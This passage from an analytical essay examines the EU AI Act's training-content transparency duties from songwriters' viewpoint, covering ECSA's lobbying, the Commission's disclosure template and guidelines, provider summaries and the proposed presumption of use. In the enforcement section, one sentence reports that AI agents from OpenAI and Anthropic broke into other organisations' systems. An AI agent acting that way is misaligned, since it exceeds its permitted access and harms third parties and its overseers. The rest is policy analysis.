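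The Act's wording still fits the opposing reading better than the coalition's. The coalition's argument from the three-step test is stronger, because the Act does not address whether training on copyrighted works passes that test.

The coalition also made the political argument that extending the exception to generative AI now would present creators with an "undemocratic" fait accompli and excuse companies for years of copying without permission. This explains the coalition's anger, but it does not affect what the Directive meant when the copying took place.

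Its argument about contracts is particularly relevant to songwriters. The contracts by which creators transfer their rights were not written with AI in mind, so the coalition wanted creators to keep the power to refuse AI uses even after a transfer. It also wanted them to help design the technical systems for opting out. Publishers and labels would have less reason to welcome a veto, because they could no longer rely on their existing contracts to license songs for AI training.

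### Lindvall's response

In her foreword to ECSA's activity report for 2023 and early 2024, Lindvall welcomed the Act as "a positive first step for the protection of our works". She mentioned compliance with EU copyright law and the "important transparency obligations", and promised that ECSA would press for an implementation that properly valued creators' work. She wrote that policymakers "have heard our concerns", introducing her comments on both music streaming and AI, but did not claim that ECSA had secured any particular provision of the Act.

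ECSA's newsletters report other remarks only in paraphrase. On 22 February 2024, Lindvall emphasised "consent, credit and compensation" when she spoke about AI at an EU conference on music in Brussels. The panel included Irina Orssich of the European Commission. The ambassadors had approved the final text by then, so the discussion could affect only later steps.

On 26 April, the day after the joint statement, Lindvall joined a panel at a meeting of independent music publishers in Dublin. According to ECSA's April newsletter, she called for maximum transparency and creator consent, and pointed out that the Copyright Directive "was not created with AI in mind". This was one of the coalition's central arguments.

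### The letters on implementation

After the European elections of June 2024, the coalition wrote to the new members of Parliament. ECSA's *Joint letter to Members of the European Parliament* (2024), dated 23 July, repeats much of the April statement but goes further on consent, which the signatories now wanted for "any AI-related use" of creators' works and personal data. They also said that it was "virtually impossible" for creators to take legal action without transparency.

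The signatories overgeneralised when they wrote that developers had trained all existing generative models "in full opacity", because artists had been able to search the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. It was also unclear whether the signatories wanted to keep AI training out of the exception or negotiate conditions for including it. They asked members of Parliament to question whether the exception applied to generative AI at all, but also to clarify "the terms of its extension" to generative AI.

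The letter was more cautious about payment than the April statement, in which the coalition had called for compensation for all current and future AI output to which creators' work had contributed. Such compensation would be difficult to calculate, since people can seldom tell from a model's output which songs influenced it. In July the coalition asked politicians only to "consider" effective ways of paying creators for AI output, and warned that payment must not become an excuse for replacing human work.

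On 30 October, ECSA signed an open letter to the Commission with a wider group of rightsholders, including GESAC, the European Federation of Journalists and associations of film and television producers (Walfisz, 2024, *Creators demand EU 'meaningfully implement' AI Act*). The signatories accused AI companies of taking their content "on an industrial scale" and asked for "meaningful implementation" of the summary and the copyright policy.

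This alliance made sense at that stage. Creators and companies disagreed about who should have the final say over a licence, but both needed to know what developers had used. The AI Office had not yet settled its template, and a vague summary would have been of little use to either record labels or songwriters.

The coalition of 13 also continued to write on its own, addressing two new members of the Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Glenn Micallef, on 4 December in ECSA's *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on Europe’s creative communities* (2024). It complained that the Commission appeared to have adopted a broad interpretation of the exception "without democratic overview". Against this interpretation, it cited a study commissioned by the German Authors' Rights Initiative, which represents creators. The study found that the exception does not cover generative AI.

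In the letter, the coalition also answered the developers' argument about trade secrets. It accepted that a company could have legitimate secrets if it had acquired its training material legally, but not if it was hiding unauthorised use of copyrighted works. "A recipe may remain secret but that does not justify stealing the ingredients," it wrote. The distinction is fair in principle but hard to apply, because outsiders usually need to know which works a company used before they can show that it used them without permission. The argument would better support disclosing sources in every case, while letting developers keep secret how they filter, combine and train on the material.

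## How the duty works in practice and Lindvall's verdict, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, the Commission published three documents that determine how the new duties work in practice. The voluntary Code of Practice of 10 July deals with duties such as the copyright policy. The guidelines of 18 July explain which models the duties cover. The template of 24 July is the form for the training-content summary.

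On 28 March 2025, while the Code was still in draft, major copyright holders complained that it "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors and performers whose content AI companies' crawlers encounter, according to Fortune (2025).

### What providers must disclose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the reasons for it.

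| Part of the form | What a provider must disclose | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data overall | Whether it used text, images, audio or video; a broad size range for each; general types of content | Exact amounts and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders or their representatives, and for which media | Licensors, works and terms |
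| Other private datasets | Names of the main datasets that are publicly known; a general description of the others | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped websites | Its crawlers and how they behave; the collection period; the types of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used people's conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services | Amounts and personal information |
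| AI-generated data | The general-purpose models that produced it | Amounts |
| Opt-outs | How it identified and respected them | Which sites or works it left out |

The size ranges are very wide. For audio, a provider chooses one of three: less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, or more than 1 million. At three and a half minutes per song, the middle range covers about 170,000 to 17 million songs.

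A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data the provider used in that medium. Small and medium-sized companies only have to list the top 5% of scraped domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but providers may refuse.

### A songwriter looks for her lyrics

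Suppose a songwriter suspects that a developer trained a chatbot on her lyrics from a particular website, so she looks for the site among the scraped domains in the developer's summary. If the developer scraped 500,000 domains, it has to list only 50,000. A site with the lyrics to a million songs might be among them, but her own site with 40 songs almost certainly would not.

Even a large lyrics site could be missing from the list. The Commission wants the list to be "representative" across text, images, audio and video, but did not explain how to compare these types of data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) warned that a provider could read this as allowing a single combined ranking, and could choose a measure that minimised what it had to disclose. For example, if a provider ranked domains by file size, video sites would push most lyrics sites down the list.

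If the site is listed, the songwriter knows that the developer trained on something from it. She doesn't know whether her page was included, or whether the developer copied it before or after an opt-out. The listing would still give her a reason to write to the developer, and some evidence if she went to court.

If the site isn't listed, she learns very little. The developer may not have used it, or it may have been too small for the list. The developer may also have obtained the page through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, in which case the summary would name Common Crawl as a public dataset and would not have to list the site. If the site had licensed its lyrics to the developer, the summary would show only that the developer had licences for text. The Commission considers this enough because the rightsholders are parties to the licences. But the rightsholder may be a publisher,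 and the songwriter may never have seen the contract.

She would learn even less from a real summary. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI listed categories of scraped sites, such as "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals", rather than domains. It named Common Crawl but not the edition, so she would not know which one to search for her page. The collection period, from about March 2013 to May 2026, is too broad to show whether the copying came before an opt-out. Asked whether it had licences from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" but added a box for "other". It didn't mention lyrics or music, although it reported training on over a million hours of audio.

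The instructions on the form clearly require providers to list domain names, and the Commission illustrates this with "example.com". OpenAI might still defend its categories by pointing to the Commission's notice, which describes the domain list as being in "summarised narrative form".

### The Commission's reasons and Open Future's criticism

The Commission limits the disclosure mainly on legal grounds. The Act requires only a summary, and the Commission concluded that a list of individual works would go beyond that. It also had to protect trade secrets. It treated the exact mix of sources and the way a provider selects its data as commercially sensitive, and required more detail about datasets that were already public. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission adds that the template limits the administrative burden to what the summary's purpose requires.

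The legal argument is convincing for individual works, but it doesn't justify letting a provider conceal who licensed material to it. The trade secrets argument is strongest for the mix of sources, which a competitor could imitate. It is weaker for the names of public websites, since competitors can crawl those too, although a list would show which sites a developer found worth collecting.

Open Future, which campaigns for openness in digital policy, had drawn up its own template with the Mozilla Foundation. It said that the Commission had adopted its categories of data sources but required less detail, and blamed industry lobbying and growing support in Brussels for simpler rules. It had wanted precise figures for the size of datasets and a separate list of the top 5% of domains, or 100,000 domains, for each medium. Separate lists would have helped the songwriter because a lyrics site would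 have been ranked only against other sources of text, though they still would not have shown whether the developer had used her song.

Open Future also criticised the timetable. The duty applied immediately to models released from 2 August 2025, but providers of older models have until August 2027. A company might therefore delay its summary by presenting a new model as an update to an old one.

### Lindvall's verdict and the music generators

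In an interview on 20 August 2025, Lindvall, speaking as president of ECSA, called the Code, the guidelines and the template "toothless and disappointing". She said the Code contained "only weak commitments" and the template's information was too general for authors to find out whether developers had used their works. She was right about the template, which the Commission had deliberately limited to general information.

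Lindvall was more worried about the guidelines, which she said "clearly state" that models for generating music, "such as those by Suno AI and Udio", are outside the Act's obligations. Both companies' tools produce complete songs from a written description, so they compete more directly with songwriters than a chatbot does.

Her claim is largely correct for the training-content summary. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission uses a two-part test as a first indication of whether a model is general-purpose. Its training must have used more than 10²³ computing operations, and it must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission applies this test to a model trained with ten times that much computation specifically to generate music from prompts that include lyrics. The model passes, because singing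 counts as speech, but the Commission says it is not a general-purpose model if making music is all it can do competently.

The example names no company, and the Commission says each model needs its own assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. So Lindvall was too definite about Suno and Udio, although their models seem to fit the description.

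The Commission's reasoning is also open to challenge. It accepts that some image generators are general-purpose because they can produce a wide range of pictures for many tasks. A music generator can produce advertising jingles, film scores and pop songs, yet the Commission treats these as one narrow task.

Lindvall also overstated her case if she meant that none of the Act's obligations apply. Under separate rules, companies such as Suno and Udio must mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026). Those rules took effect in August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December for systems already on the market. The marking helps listeners identify a generated song but does not show songwriters what the model was trained on.

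She predicted that authors would be left with "expensive and lengthy legal battles". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had stressed that the AI Act "in no way affects existing EU copyright laws", as Euronews (2025) reported. Both points had some merit. On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the music generator Suno had infringed copyright in six well-known songs by training on them and reproducing them. It ordered the company to stop and to disclose its revenue so that damages could be set. The ruling was not final, and Suno said it was considering an appeal. GEMA, the German collecting society, won the case under copyright law without any help from the summary, but it has far more money for litigation than most songwriters.

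### What providers have published

For most of the first year, the largest developers ignored the duty. By December 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major new models without a meaningful summary, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). In January 2026, researchers found only five documents they could assess, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five, from Microsoft, was not labelled as the required summary.

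In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored each document on up to 242 points, giving more weight to important ones such as the sources of data. They graded transparency (how clear and complete the information was) separately from usefulness (whether people could find it, understand it and act on it). The Swiss AI Initiative produced the best summary, for its open model Apertus. The researchers argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that if small teams could manage this, well-funded companies could too.

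That is a good answer to the claim that the form is too much work, but a less persuasive one to the concern about trade secrets, because open-source teams have less reason to hide their data. A high grade also doesn't always mean a lot of disclosure. The image-generation company Bria AI scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

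Many large developers published training-data summaries shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries. Their average grades were about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

The Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Some wrote only that they "may" use a particular filter. Mistral didn't name its crawler, although website owners need the name to block it. The summaries were also hard to find, and the researchers came across some only by accident.

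The number has since doubled to 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The Lab believes another 46 models need a summary but could not find one for them. This judgement is preliminary, since one summary may cover several related models.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness | A model for which the Lab found no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
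| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ | None listed |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C | Devstral 2 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C | None listed |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ | None listed |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ | None listed |

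### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. It describes two groups of requests, one about safety and one about copyright and transparency. The second group was aimed especially at companies that had not published summaries or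 taken part in voluntary talks with the AI Office.

The requests that received the most attention had little to do with songwriters. They followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring how people used the models. By early December, there were no reports of a fine over a training-content summary.

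### Trade secrets and the presumption of use

In a keynote at an ECSA conference in Brussels on 2 June 2026, *Authors' Rights and Music Streaming in the Age of AI* (2026), Lindvall said, "The transparency we were promised is hidden behind trade secrets." She compared AI companies to a fast-food manufacturer that steals its ingredients, refuses to say where they came from and expects farmers to prove the produce was theirs. Coca-Cola may have a secret recipe, she added, but it still has to show what is in each bottle and pay its suppliers.

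The comparison with Coca-Cola gives Lindvall limited support, because the Commission could say that its template works much like a food label, which lists sugar without naming the farm that grew it. Trade secrecy explains only part of the problem. It is one of the Commission's reasons for letting providers withhold the names of their licensors and the exact mix of their data, but the template requires them to name their most important scraped domains. OpenAI's failure to do so is a matter for enforcement.

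Lindvall's point about the farmers is stronger, because the developer holds almost all the evidence. She said creators should not have to prove that AI companies used their works, and that the law should otherwise "presume — correctly — that they already scraped the entire web".

The European Parliament had recommended a similar solution on 10 March, in a resolution adopted by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to ECSA (2026), the resolution called for full transparency about protected works in AI training, including a "rebuttable presumption" of use for any generative model or system on the EU market. Lindvall welcomed the vote as "an important step" and urged the Commission to propose a law. She had supported the idea in August 2025, when it was in Axel Voss's draft of the resolution.

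A rebuttable presumption is a claim that a court accepts as true unless the other side disproves it. In the earlier example, the burden of proof would move from the songwriter to the developer, which would have to show that it had not copied her lyrics from the website, perhaps with crawl records or a search of its training data. If it had kept no records, it would probably lose on this point. Publishers, labels and collecting societies had requested a narrower version in 2023, which would have applied only to companies without records.

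The presumption would also close the gap Lindvall had found in the guidelines, because Parliament's wording covers any generative model or system, including music generators that are not general-purpose models.

The presumption would not decide whether the copying was lawful. The developer could admit using the lyrics and still rely on the text and data mining exception. The presumption would therefore help most where a rightsholder had opted out or the developer had used a pirate site. It would help in many more cases if the Court of Justice ruled that the exception does not cover generative AI.

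There are reasonable objections to the idea. A developer can search its data for a page of lyrics, but would find it harder to prove that millions of hours of audio contain no altered copy of a recording. Small companies would find such searches expensive, and developers of older models may not have the records they need. Developers might also have to reveal confidential data to defend themselves, although a court could limit who saw it. Some of these problems would be smaller if the author first had to provide basic evidence, for example that the lyrics were on a public website when the developer was collecting data.

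Parliament's resolution does not bind the Commission. Lindvall was still asking for a new legal framework in her keynote at the June conference, immediately before Virkkunen gave the opening remarks. In its notice on the template, the Commission had advised rightsholders in a dispute with a provider to try mediation or use existing remedies.
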